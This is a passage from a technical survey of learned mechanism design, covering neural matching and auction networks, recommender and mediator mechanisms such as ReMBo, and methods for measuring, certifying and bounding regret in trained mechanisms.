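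For each worker-firm pair, the stability penalty multiplies the worker's expected gain from switching to the firm by the firm's expected gain from switching to the worker. Both gains are calculated from evenly spaced utilities based on the rankings. Suppose a worker and a firm are matched to each other half the time, and otherwise each gets a partner whose utility is 1/3 lower. The penalty for that pair is (0.5 × 1/3)² = 1/36. If only one of them wants to switch, the penalty is zero, because the other won't leave its match. The average penalty is zero exactly when the mechanism is stable on all profiles except a set with probability zero.

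The loss weighs the stability penalty against regret, and training with different weights traces out a frontier between stability and truthfulness. For several distributions of preferences, the learned mechanisms combined the two much better than random mixtures of deferred acceptance and serial dictatorship. But serial dictatorship is a weak benchmark because it can match people against their will. Ravindranath and colleagues chose it because they knew of no more suitable truthful mechanism.

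Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, made serial dictatorship trainable. Their network, NeuralSD, uses public information about the agents to compute the order in which they choose, and it learns to do this from examples of good matchings. An agent's reported preferences don't affect its place in the order, so the mechanism is always truthful and the loss needs no regret term.

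## Mechanisms that recommend actions: lying, disobeying and opting out

An auction or a matching rule determines the outcome, but a navigation app can only suggest a route. Economists call a mechanism that gives advice a mediator or a recommender mechanism. It collects agents' reports of their private types and recommends an action to each agent, who then chooses what to do. As before, agents can gain by lying or by opting out, but they can also gain by disobeying the recommendation.

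### A lie that pays only with disobedience

Suppose Ana and Ben are driving to the city. The main road takes 30 minutes if one of them uses it and 45 if both do. The ring road always takes 40. An app sends Ben along the main road and Ana along the ring road. If Ana ignored the app's advice, she would share the main road with Ben and need 45 minutes, so she follows it.

If Ana were going to the stadium instead, she would have to cross the main road at a slow junction, so the app would send Ben along the ring road. Ana gains nothing by claiming to be going to the stadium and then following the directions there. But if she makes that claim and then takes the main road to the city, she has the road to herself and arrives in 30 minutes. She saves ten minutes by lying and disobeying together, though neither helps her on its own.

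Incentive compatibility (IC) for a recommender mechanism therefore has to rule out lying, disobeying, and combinations of the two, known as double deviations. The matching solution concept is communication equilibrium, which *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) traces to Myerson (1982) and Forges (1986). The revelation principle still applies, so a designer can consider only mechanisms in which everyone reports honestly and obeys. If the mediator can check the reported types, IC only has to rule out disobedience. *The power of mediators* (2025) calls the solution concept for this case a Bayesian solution.

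The need for honest reports can make advice useless. Dai and Merotto study firms that sell similar products and each want their rivals to charge more. If each firm privately knows its costs, no mediator can do better than no communication. If each firm privately knows its demand, a mediator can help, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals, but it sometimes learns that all the others did too, which helps it set its price. Whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, the best total with honest reporting is strictly below what a mediator that already knew their private information could achieve.

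### ReMBo: a policy for the whole game

Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, trained neural networks to advise agents who have private types and act repeatedly in an environment whose state responds to their actions, like traffic on a road. Each agent reports its type once. The mechanism, ReMBo, then recommends a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) to each agent and plays no further part. There are no payments. The designer needs a simulator of the game but not a formula for it.

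Guresti and colleagues restrict the policies in three ways. Recommendations are public, so the incentives don't depend on keeping secrets. Policies depend only on the current state, so they are simpler to carry out. They are also deterministic, which avoids errors in generating random numbers but rules out some equilibria.

Let M(v) be the policies that the mechanism recommends when the types are v, and let M₋ᵢ be the part addressed to everyone except agent i. If agent i stays out, the others receive a separate set of policies, N₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ). With πᵢ′ for any policy agent i might choose for itself, the two violations are

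IC: E over v of [max over vᵢ′ and πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ′, M₋ᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − Uᵢ(vᵢ; M(v))]

IR: E over v of [max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ′, N₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ)) − Uᵢ(vᵢ; M(v))]

The IC formula lets the agent choose its lie and its policy together, so it covers double deviations. Guresti and colleagues call the condition Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, but the formula takes the maximum inside the average over all types. It therefore measures expected ex post regret, as if the agent knew everyone's type when it picked its lie. This is partly realistic, because the recommendations are public and an agent sees the others' policies before it chooses whether to obey. But it has to choose its report earlier, without that knowledge.

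The IR formula has a different problem. It can be negative for some types, and these negative values cancel positive ones in the average. Suppose half of Ana's types would gain 1 by staying out and the other half would lose 1. Her average violation is zero, but she would refuse to take part half the time. Guresti and colleagues state that if the two violations are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then taking part, reporting honestly and obeying is an approximate equilibrium with an error of max{ε₁, ε₂}. Ana's example contradicts this. Counting negative gains as zero would repair the result, but the error would be ε₁ + ε₂, because an agent could lie when it has one type and stay out when it has another.

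Guresti and colleagues didn't want to fix tolerances for the two violations in advance, so they maximise

E[social welfare] − λ₁ × (total IC violation) − λ₂ × (total IR violation).

### Three losses and no inner search

Finding the maximum over πᵢ′ is a reinforcement-learning problem, and solving it for every agent after every update of the mechanism would take far too long. ReMBo instead trains two kinds of value network alongside the mechanism. Qᵢ(s, a, …) estimates what agent i would earn by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, while the others follow their recommended policies. Vᵢ(s, …) estimates what agent i would earn by obeying.

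The training loss is α₀ × L_RL + α₁ × L_IC + α₂ × L_IR. The first term is a standard reinforcement-learning loss that treats the sum of the agents' rewards as a single reward to maximise. The other two add up the following amounts over agents:

L_IC,i = E over s of [Σ over vᵢ′ and a of max{0, Qᵢ(s, a, M₋ᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ), vᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, M(v), vᵢ)}]

L_IR,i = E over s of [Σ over a of max{0, Qᵢ(s, a, N₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ), vᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, M(v), vᵢ)}]

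In L_IR, a separately trained Q network estimates the value of staying out.

These losses add up every positive gain, while the definitions take only the largest. Both are zero when no deviation is profitable, but they can rank imperfect mechanisms differently. A mechanism with one profitable deviation, worth 2, has a regret of 2 and a loss of 2. A mechanism with three, each worth 1, has a regret of 1 and a loss of 3, so minimising the loss would favour the first despite its larger regret. The sum also counts simple disobedience once for every report that leaves the others' policies unchanged. The same weight therefore penalises deviations more heavily in games with more types or more actions.

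The recommended actions are discrete, so a small change in the mechanism's parameters usually leaves them unchanged, and the gradient is zero. ReMBo therefore uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which adds random noise to the network's score for each action. The forward computation picks the action with the highest noisy score, while the backward computation uses the gradient of the softmax probabilities. If the noisy scores are 2 and 1, the value networks receive the first action as a definite choice, but the gradient is the one for probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This gives an approximate direction for improving the mechanism.

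All the networks learn from one shared replay buffer, a store of past states, joint actions, rewards and next states. The value networks can learn from any recorded move, whichever policy produced it, so the same data is used to estimate welfare, the value of disobeying and the value of staying out.

### A game of Chicken

Two of the test games are repeated versions of simple two-player games with private types. In Chicken, Ana and Ben each choose Chicken or Dare, and each is either risk-averse or risk-taking. The paper's tables give these payoffs for one round:

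| Own action and the other's | Risk-averse player | Risk-taking player |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken against Chicken | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken against Dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare against Chicken | 3 | 3 |
| Dare against Dare | 0 | 1 |

According to the paper's text, two risk takers play classic Chicken, in which the worst outcome is for both players to dare. In the paper's tables, however, two risk-averse players play that game, and a risk taker does better by daring, whatever the other player does. The calculations here follow the tables.

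Suppose both players are risk takers. If the mechanism tells Ana to play Chicken and Ben to dare, they get 0 and 3, for a welfare of 3, but Ana could raise her payoff to 1 by daring too. Both daring is an equilibrium in which each gets 1, for a welfare of 2. With a weight of λ on the gain from disobeying, the first recommendation scores 3 − λ and the second scores 2, which is higher once λ exceeds 1. In ReMBo's loss, Ana's gain counts once for each of her two possible reports if Ben's instruction is the same after both, and the threshold is then 0.5.

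Ben can also gain by lying about his attitude to risk. Suppose Ana is a risk taker and Ben is risk-averse, and the mechanism tells Ana to dare and Ben to play Chicken, which gives him a payoff of 1. If he claims to be a risk taker, the mechanism tells Ana to play Chicken, and he can dare and get 3.

No deterministic mechanism removes every incentive to deviate in this game. Both types always do better when the other player is told to play Chicken, so neither player's instruction can depend on the other's report. A risk taker must be told to dare. A risk-averse player must be told to play Chicken against a risk taker, and therefore against everyone. But when two risk-averse players meet, each expects the other to play Chicken and would rather dare.

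The table compares three mechanisms when all four pairs of types are equally likely. The figures are averages per round, and violations are summed over both players, with negative gains counted as zero. If one player stays out, the mechanism recommends that the other dare.

| Mechanism | Welfare | IC violation | IR violation | Both violations as ReMBo's loss counts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse players play Chicken and risk takers dare, but if both are risk takers Ana plays Chicken | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
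| Risk-averse players play Chicken, risk takers dare | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ana plays Chicken if risk-averse, and dares otherwise. Ben always dares | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the two violations are weighted equally, the second mechanism is the best of the three at any penalty weight above 0.25. Under ReMBo's loss, the third mechanism scores better than the second at penalty weights above 3, although its total violation is no smaller and its welfare is 21% lower. Guresti and colleagues used a penalty weight of 50.

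### How heavy the weights need to be

In traffic, too, a fairly small weight can be enough to enforce an equilibrium. Suppose ten drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 unit of time and a road whose time equals the share of drivers on it. Total time is lowest, at 7.5, if five drivers take each road. But each driver on the slow road could then cut their time from 1 to 0.6 by switching, so the gains from deviating add up to 2. If nine drivers take the variable road, nobody gains by switching, but total time is 9.1. If the gains are penalized with weight λ, the equilibrium is the best recommendation whenever λ is above 3.5. A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as requiring an equilibrium, and total time is 1.6 above the minimum.

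Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, proved a general version for finite games in which the mediator may randomise. They describe training as a zero-sum game between a mediator and a deviator who looks for profitable deviations. There is always a critical weight above which the penalised problem has the same solutions as the problem with strict constraints. With the flat entry fee discussed earlier, by contrast, no finite weight brought the violation to zero, because the buyers' values were continuous.

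The critical weight can be large, which makes deep reinforcement learning harder because the networks must precisely estimate rewards over a wider range. Zhang and colleagues found that their deep-learning solver could not handle the weighted version, so they set a target for the objective and solve a game in which the deviator can either point to a shortfall from the target or exploit a profitable deviation. If the mediator can avoid losing, the target is attainable and the researchers raise it. Otherwise they lower it. Rewards stay between −2 and 2, and halving the search range seven times locates the best value to within 1% of the original range. ReMBo's weights multiply a term in the mechanism's loss, not the rewards, so they don't widen the range of the value networks' targets in the same way, but they can still outweigh the welfare term.

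### What ReMBo achieved

Guresti and colleagues tested ReMBo in five kinds of game:

- repeated Chicken
- repeated Stag Hunt, with types that prefer either the stag or the rabbit
- a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, whose type is one of two destinations and who can change lanes twice
- a congestion game in which ten drivers share a starting point and have one of three destinations
- a congestion game in which ten drivers cross a set of intersections between random start and end points

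They added the incentive terms to three existing multi-agent learning methods (MA-TD3, VDN and DQN with a team reward) and compared each modified method with its original, which maximises only the sum of rewards. They ran five random seeds and report medians and quartiles. With α₀ set to 1, the weight on each incentive term was 50 in the matrix and lane-changing games. In the congestion games it was 20 for MA-TD3 and 100 for VDN and DQN.

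In the matrix games, ReMBo generally had somewhat lower welfare than the original methods but smaller violations, and in Chicken the incentive to misreport was several times smaller. In the lane-changing game, ReMBo learned faster and usually reached higher welfare than the original methods, with VDN as the exception. VDN also came close to ReMBo on incentives, but slowly. In the congestion games, the welfare results were mixed, with several wins for ReMBo, but its violations were smaller in every comparison.

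The gains in welfare are surprising, because the original methods were trained only to maximize welfare and could have learned any mechanism that ReMBo learned. They must have stopped short of the best welfare they could have reached. Guresti and colleagues conjecture that ReMBo explores better because its search for deviations adds moves to the shared buffer that the agents would otherwise rarely make. They didn't test this, for example by giving the original methods the same extra experience. In their published pseudocode, the buffer stores only moves that follow the main mechanism, with some random exploration, so it isn't clear how moves by deviating agents would get in. Another possible explanation is that the incentive terms give the network information about how each driver is doing, while a team reward for 30 drivers gives little information about any one of them.

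ReMBo also needs to know how rewards depend on types. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) drops this assumption and studies a platform that sees only whether users follow its suggestions. The platform must learn from this which recommendations leave users little to gain by deviating. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator that doesn't know the players' utilities can also pay them.

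### Punishing those who stay out

An agent that stays out of an auction usually gets nothing, but an agent that stays out of ReMBo still has to play the game against the others. Its outside option therefore depends on N₋ᵢ, which the designer also trains. Training can lower the IR violation by making participation better or by making refusal worse, and the second is often easier. Since N₋ᵢ doesn't affect the outcome when everyone takes part, the designer can punish refusal without reducing welfare.

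A low IR violation therefore doesn't imply that agents are better off than they would be without the mechanism. If Ana and Ben are both risk-averse, Chicken without a mediator has an equilibrium in which Ana dares, Ben gives way and Ana gets 3. But if Ben will dare whenever Ana stays out of the mechanism, she gets at most 1 by staying out, so any recommendation that gives her at least 1 satisfies IR for her, even if it gives her less than 3.

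Guresti and colleagues describe the result as the harshest possible punishment. The loss requires less than that, because it falls to zero once an agent no longer gains by staying out. Their algorithm also trains N₋ᵢ for the welfare of the agents who remain, which works against punishments that also hurt those agents.

Players may also be unwilling to punish someone who stays out. Suppose Ana is a risk taker who stays out, and Ben is risk-averse. The mechanism tells Ben to dare, and Ana's best reply is to dare too. Ben then gets 0, but he could get 1 by playing Chicken. If Ana expects him to do that, the threat fails and she can dare and get 3. The equilibrium therefore isn't subgame perfect, meaning that some of its threats would not be worth carrying out.

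Guresti and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that agents would run the recommended policies as code, which is hard to rewrite and retrain during play. However, their IC condition assumes that an agent can replace its recommended policy with the best alternative, and an agent that can do that can also refuse to punish.

A designer can instead compare each agent's payoff from taking part with what it would get if all the agents acted on their own. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) trains agents to propose joint commitments, which the others may reject. A Lagrange multiplier penalises proposals that leave any agent worse off than if everyone had acted independently, so no threat is necessary.

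### Mediators that act for the agents

Another solution is to let the mediator carry out the actions. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), each agent chooses whether to commit to a mediator that will act on its behalf. The mediator decides what to do for each possible group of committed agents, called a coalition. Committed agents can't disobey, and they have no types to report, so the only remaining problem is getting agents to commit.

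Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator to maximise the coalition's total reward under two constraints. The first is that an agent that commits must do at least as well, on average, as if it had stayed out. They call this incentive compatibility, although it corresponds to individual rationality here. The second, which they call encouragement, is that an agent that stays out must do no better, on average, than if it had committed. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, as in RegretFormer.

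The second constraint matters when agents outside the coalition can benefit from what it does. Suppose three agents each have one unit that they can keep or put into a common fund, which doubles the total and shares it equally among all three. If a mediator always contributes for any coalition of two or more, and all three agents commit, each gains 1 compared with everyone keeping their unit. If one stays out, it gains 4/3 and the other two gain 1/3 each, so an agent prefers to stay out when the other two commit. If the mediator contributes for a coalition of two only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by committing, so it has no reason to stay out.

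In training, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for a coalition of two. The table gives the agents' average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator doesn't punish outsiders but only cooperates less when the coalition is incomplete. But the outsiders' rewards have a negative weight in the loss, and elsewhere they describe the learned policy as punishing free-riding. In the example, cooperating less also lowers the two insiders' reward from 1/3 to 1/4. Unlike Ben in Chicken, the insiders can't back out, because they have already handed over control.

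The participation constraint matters when the best outcome for the group hurts one member. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player can sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. A mediator trained without constraints learned to choose the sacrifice 85% of the time when both players committed to it, so the second player stopped committing. The best mediator that both players would accept chooses cooperation and sacrifice with equal probability, which gives the second player 1 on average and a total welfare of 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and reached about 4.35.

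Longer commitments make it easier to get agents to participate. In a two-step game, cooperation in the first step lowers the first agent's payoff by 1 and raises the second agent's by 4, and cooperation in the second step raises both payoffs by 2. When agents could decide at every step (ex post individual rationality), the first agent committed in the first step only 1% of the time. When a single decision covered both steps (ex ante individual rationality), it committed 99% of the time, because it gained 1 overall.

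### Selling information

In data markets, the seller's product is a recommendation. Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2023), in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, study a seller who knows the state of the world and buyers who each have to guess it. A buyer with value v gets v for a correct guess. The seller sells an experiment, which is a rule for sending signals that depend on the state. Each signal can take the form of a recommended guess. A buyer's type consists of its value and its prior belief about the state. The buyer can misreport either one and then ignore the recommendation.

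Suppose a buyer thinks state 1 has probability 0.7 and state 0 has probability 0.3. An experiment recommends the correct guess 20% of the time in state 1 and 10% of the time in state 0. An obedient buyer would be right 17% of the time, while a buyer who always did the opposite would be right 83% of the time. The mechanism therefore fails the test of obedience, even though the experiment is informative.

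With a single buyer, the designer can offer a menu of experiments with prices and let the buyer choose, which removes any reason to lie or disobey. If the buyer's value is 1 and its belief in one of two states is uniform between 0 and 1, the worth of full information to the buyer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The buyer accepts a price of p with probability 1 − 2p, so a price of 0.25 maximizes average revenue, at 0.125. The trained menu had exactly this price and revenue.

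With several buyers, Ravindranath and colleagues adapt RegretNet and its augmented Lagrangian. For any misreport, the buyer's most profitable disobedience is to pick the state that is most likely after each signal. The regret can therefore include the gain from the best disobedience exactly, whereas ReMBo adds up the gains from all actions. Only the misreport needs a gradient search. For Bayesian IC, this search can reuse the other types in the training batch as candidate lies, because the expected result of a lie doesn't depend on the buyer's true type. If beliefs are fixed and publicly known, an earlier result shows that checking truthfulness and obedience separately is enough.

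The buyers compete, so a buyer loses α × v when its rival guesses correctly. The seller can therefore threaten to give the rival full information if a buyer stays out. With the beliefs above, a value of 0.8 and α = 0.5, the buyer would then expect 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.16. If neither buyer gets any information, each expects 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.35) = 0.28. The buyer would therefore pay up to 0.12 to stop the seller from informing the rival, even if it received no information itself. This threat is more credible than ReMBo's, because the rival benefits from using the information and only the seller has to commit to carrying out the threat.

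Revenue therefore rises with competition. For two buyers with values between 0 and 1 and even beliefs, revenue rose from 0.40 at α = 0.5 to 1.05 at α = 2 under Bayesian IC. In most cases, the learned revenue slightly exceeded the theoretical optimum, by up to about 5% under ex post IC, even though measured regret was below 0.001.

The optimal mechanism for ex post IC was unknown, and Ravindranath and colleagues inferred one from the trained networks. They then proved that it is optimal when there are two states, all buyers share the same belief and the distribution of values meets a standard regularity condition. The mechanism uses Myerson's virtual value, which is 2v − 1 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two buyers, each gets full information if its virtual value is at least α times the other's. If α = 0.5 and Ana's value is 0.8 while Ben's is 0.5, their virtual values are 0.6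 and 0. Ana learns the state, but Ben does not, because he would need a virtual value of at least 0.3. If Ben's value were 0.7, his virtual value would be 0.4 and both would learn the state.

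## How far a small measured violation can be trusted

A measured regret of 0.001 can mislead a designer in four ways. The search for profitable lies may have missed a better one. A few types may be able to gain much more than the average. Real agents may differ from the simulated ones. A lie that gains only 0.001 may still change the outcome considerably.

### Lies that the search misses

Measured regret is the gain from the best misreport that a search found. Since the truthful report is one of the candidates, measured regret is always at least zero and at most the true regret, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*.

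Ivanov and colleagues trained three kinds of network with 50 search steps per update and retested them with 1,000. The longer search found more regret in 26 of 30 comparisons. With a regret budget of 0.1% of revenue, the regret it found was at most 1.8 times the budget. With a budget of 0.01%, the regret reached 3.7 times the budget in a RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, which had appeared to be within its budget during training.

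More steps don't help a search for profitable lies that is stuck at a local optimum, but trying lies optimised against another network can. Ivanov and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of auctions with two or three bidders and three to seven items. EquivariantNet, a network that ignores the order of bidders and items, seemed to earn the most, with revenue of 2.89 compared with 2.70 for RegretFormer. But lies optimised against the other networks worked better on EquivariantNet than those from its own search. With these lies, its measured regret was 0.010 per bidder, two and a half times RegretFormer's.

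A close copy of a low-regret network can also have much higher regret. With three bidders and ten items, Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretNet to imitate a RegretFormer. The copy earned the same revenue, but its regret was 0.027, compared with 0.002 for the RegretFormer.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* gives a quick test for failed searches. For each item, it finds the most a bidder could gain by changing only the report for that item. The largest of these gains is a lower bound on the true regret, so a gradient search that returns less has failed. The bound is exact if the best misreport changes a single report, and it weakens as bidders want more items. Suppose a seller gives one buyer ten items, each worth 0.5 to the buyer, and charges 2% of every report. Reporting 0 for everything saves the buyer 0.1, which is the true regret, but changing one report saves at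 most 0.01, so the bound is only 0.01. The paper therefore combines the test with a gradient search that starts from structured points instead of random ones.

### Certifying a small network

In Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, an exact calculation replaces the search. The networks use ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is a patchwork of linear pieces, and an integer program can describe it exactly. Suppose a node has input a and output x, and a is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program adds a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

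x ≥ 0, x ≥ a, x ≤ u × δ, x ≤ a − l × (1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force x to equal a. If δ is 0, the first and third force x to equal 0. The solver then maximises one bidder's utility over all possible reports, with the other bidders' reports fixed. It rules out combinations of switches until it has proved that no better lie exists.

RegretNet's softmax is curved, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which picks the probabilities closest to the network's scores. For example, it turns scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. RegretNet's payment formula is also awkward because it multiplies a fraction by a reported value, and both depend on the misreport. One version of the network keeps this formula, which makes the program harder to solve. The other outputs payments directly and penalises violations of individual rationality (IR).

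The table gives average results for values between 0 and 1. In the rows marked "simplified", a training term encourages each node to stay on one side of zero, so that it needs no switch. The last column shows the time needed to certify one bidder at one profile.

| Auction | IR | Regret found by search | Certified regret | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
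| 1 bidder, 2 items, simplified | Built in | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items, simplified | Penalty | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, first bidder | Built in | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, simplified, first bidder | Built in | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, simplified, first bidder | Penalty | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

A gradient search of 1,000 steps found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. The two columns come from different random profiles, but with two bidders the gaps between them are about ten times the sampling error.

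These percentages don't apply directly to RegretNet's published results. Dütting and colleagues searched from 1,000 random starting points per bidder and profile, which should miss less of the gain from misreporting. The certified networks also let bidders gain more by misreporting than RegretNet did, and Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the architecture or the tuning was the cause.

Certification is also slow. With two bidders and three items, a single certificate took 161 seconds on average, even though the networks had only one or two hidden layers of 128 nodes. At that rate, certifying one bidder at 10,000 profiles would take about 19 days.

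Kong and colleagues instead looked inside a larger network, CITransNet, an auction network that uses attention layers and public information about bidders and items. Their version had two bidders and five items. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the network's internal values as combinations of 512 features, with at most 32 active at a time. To see what a feature does, they scaled it up or down and reran the auction. For 165 of the features, this steadily shifted an outcome such as revenue or welfare.

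Kong and colleagues then repeated the misreport search for each of the 165 features. Amplifying a feature significantly raised regret in 26 cases and lowered it in 17. The largest increases came from features that leave bidders with more surplus, and doubling one of these raised average regret by 0.033. A designer could use such results to find which part of a network gives bidders a reason to lie.

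The measured figures don't settle how much regret the network has, because each one depends on a gradient search. That search took 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, so it could move the reported value for each item by only about 0.2. With five items, the reports within 0.2 of a starting point on every item make up at most 1% of all reports. Even from 60 starting points, the search couldn't reach about 40% of possible misreports.

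### Rare types with large gains

Most of the certified regrets were small, but with two bidders and two items a few profiles had regret of about 0.1, seven to nine times the average. Curry and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that some violations may be very large but affect so few types that RegretNet's measurements would miss them.

Random testing can bound how common such profiles are. Suppose a designer draws N profiles at random, computes the exact regret at each, and finds none above c. If a share q of all profiles had regret above c, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − q)ᴺ, which is below 5% once q is more than about 3/N. With 10,000 profiles, the designer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of all profiles have regret above c. If no bidder can gain more than 1, then with the same confidence the average regret over all profiles is at most about c + 0.0003.

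The acceptable share of flawed cases depends on how the mechanism is used. A 0.03% chance of a flaw hardly matters in a one-off land sale, but the flaw could occur 300 times a day in an advertising exchange that runs a million auctions daily.

Ruling out large gains at every profile is much harder. With two bidders and two items, a profile has four values, so a grid in steps of 0.01 has about 100 million points. At 5.5 seconds each, certifying one bidder at all of them would take 17 years, and the profiles between grid points would still need a separate argument. Searching over true types as well as misreports, as Liu and Zhang did for their double auction, takes less computation. It can find a type with a large gain but can't prove that none exists.

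IR violations are easier to check than gains from misreporting because checking them doesn't require searching for a profitable lie. In the two certified settings with an IR penalty, truthful bidders lost at most 0.0002 on average, but losses occurred at about 5% of profiles, and the largest was 0.008. Cancelling the outcomes that violated IR lowered revenue by less than 1%.

### Finite samples

A network could in principle have low regret on its training profiles and high regret on new ones. Dütting and colleagues proved a limit on this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of L training profiles, every auction that the network can represent satisfies

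average true regret ≤ average regret on the sample + 2Δ + C′ × √(log(1/δ)/L),

where both averages are over bidders and C′ is a constant. For bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items, Δ is at most of the order of

√(H × d × log(L × W × max{K, mn}) / L).

Here H is the number of hidden layers, K the number of nodes per layer, d the number of parameters, W a limit on the sum of their absolute values, m the number of items and n the number of bidders. The gap shrinks to zero as L grows.

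The theorem assumes that the sampled profiles are drawn independently from the same distribution as real bidders, that the mechanism is individually rational (IR), and that no bidder values any bundle at more than 1. It also assumes that the regret measured on the sample is the exact maximum gain over all misreports, so the guarantee doesn't account for a search that misses the best misreport.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful at RegretNet's scale. A network for two bidders and two items with two hidden layers of 100 nodes has about 22,000 parameters. With 640,000 profiles, the expression for Δ is about 1.1 even if W is 1, assuming the unstated constant is 1. Regret can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Reducing it to 0.001 would take more than a trillion profiles. More generally, according to the 2025 survey, learning theory tends to be too pessimistic about deep networks.

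Testing the trained auction on fresh profiles gives a better answer than the theorem. The theorem has to cover every auction that training might have chosen, but the test covers only one fixed auction, so the 3/N rule applies whatever the size of the network.

Balcan and colleagues proved a guarantee for a different quantity, interim regret, which is the most that an agent of any type can expect to gain by lying when it knows only its own type. Their method draws samples of the other agents' types, computes the average gain from each lie, and takes the largest gain over a finite grid of true types and lies. Taking this maximum can overstate regret. Suppose Ana and Ben bid for a painting in a first-price auction. Ana values it at 1, and the sample contains four values for Ben: 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A report just above 0.4 wins in two of the four cases, for an average gain of 0.3. If Ben's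 value is uniform between 0 and 1, Ana's true interim regret is 0.25.

Balcan and colleagues bounded both this error and the error from using a grid. For a first-price auction of one item with n bidders and N samples, the total is of the order of

(n + 1/κ)/√N,

leaving out logarithmic factors, where κ is an upper limit on the density of bidders' values. With two bidders and uniform values, this is 3/√N, or 0.03 for 10,000 samples. For auctions of several identical units, n is multiplied by the square of the number of units.

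The guarantee covers an agent's own rare types, because it takes the maximum over types instead of averaging. It requires that agents' types be independent of one another, and that utilities be simple enough to estimate from samples and have jumps that don't cluster. Balcan and colleagues verified these conditions for standard formats such as first-price and uniform-price auctions, but not for neural networks.

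### Bidders who differ from the training data

The guarantees so far assume that future agents come from the same distribution as the samples. Zeng and colleagues proved a bound for when they don't. If RPF-Net's average exploitability is at most ε on the training distribution F′, then on another distribution F it is at most

ε + 2 × M × v̄ × x̄ × d(F, F′),

where M is the number of resources, v̄ the highest possible value and x̄ the highest possible demand. The total variation distance d(F, F′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound holds because exploitability can never exceed M × v̄ × x̄, so a small change in probabilities can change its average only so much.

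This argument uses nothing about the network, so the bound is very general but loose. With two resources, and values and demands of at most 1, the bound rises by 0.2 if 5% of profiles are of a kind that never appeared in training. Proportional fairness, which has no protection against lying, had a measured exploitability of only 0.0037. To guarantee that RPF-Net is less exploitable than that, the distance would have to be below about 0.0008.

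Zeng and colleagues also proved a bound for finite samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, as RegretNet's does. The bound requires every agent's utility to stay above some positive minimum. Their experiments, as described, don't meet this condition, because each agent wants neither of the two resources a quarter of the time and then has zero utility.

In tests with two agents and two resources, moderate shifts in the training data did little harm. Training on values and demands with random noise raised RPF-Net's exploitability from 0.00040 to 0.00053. Training on reports from agents who had lied to exploit proportional fairness raised it to 0.00074, only 20% of the exploitability of proportional fairness itself. Nash welfare barely changed in either case.

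A change in the number of bidders can raise regret far more. Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretFormer on auctions with two bidders and five items. Its regret was 0.0007 with two bidders and two items, but 0.24 with one bidder and two items, and 0.28 with three bidders and ten items. When trained on a mixture of five auction sizes instead, RegretFormer had an average regret of 0.005 on five new sizes, compared with 0.066 for RegretNet. But the new sizes, like the training sizes, all had two or three bidders. A designer who doesn't know how many bidders will turn up should test each plausible number separately.

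### A small gain from a larger lie

Regret measures what a liar gains, which can be much less than the distance between the lie and the truth. Suppose the seller in a second-price auction also pays each bidder d times its report. If Ana has value v and reports r, and Ben's report is uniform between 0 and 1, she expects

∫₀ʳ (v − t) dt + d × r = v × r − r²/2 + d × r.

The slope of her utility in her report r is v − r + d, where v is her value, so her best report is v + d. That report gives her a utility of (v + d)²/2, while an honest report gives her v²/2 + d × v, so she gains d²/2 by misreporting. If her gain is 0.001, then d is √0.002, or about 0.045, which means she overstates her value by about 45 times what she gains.

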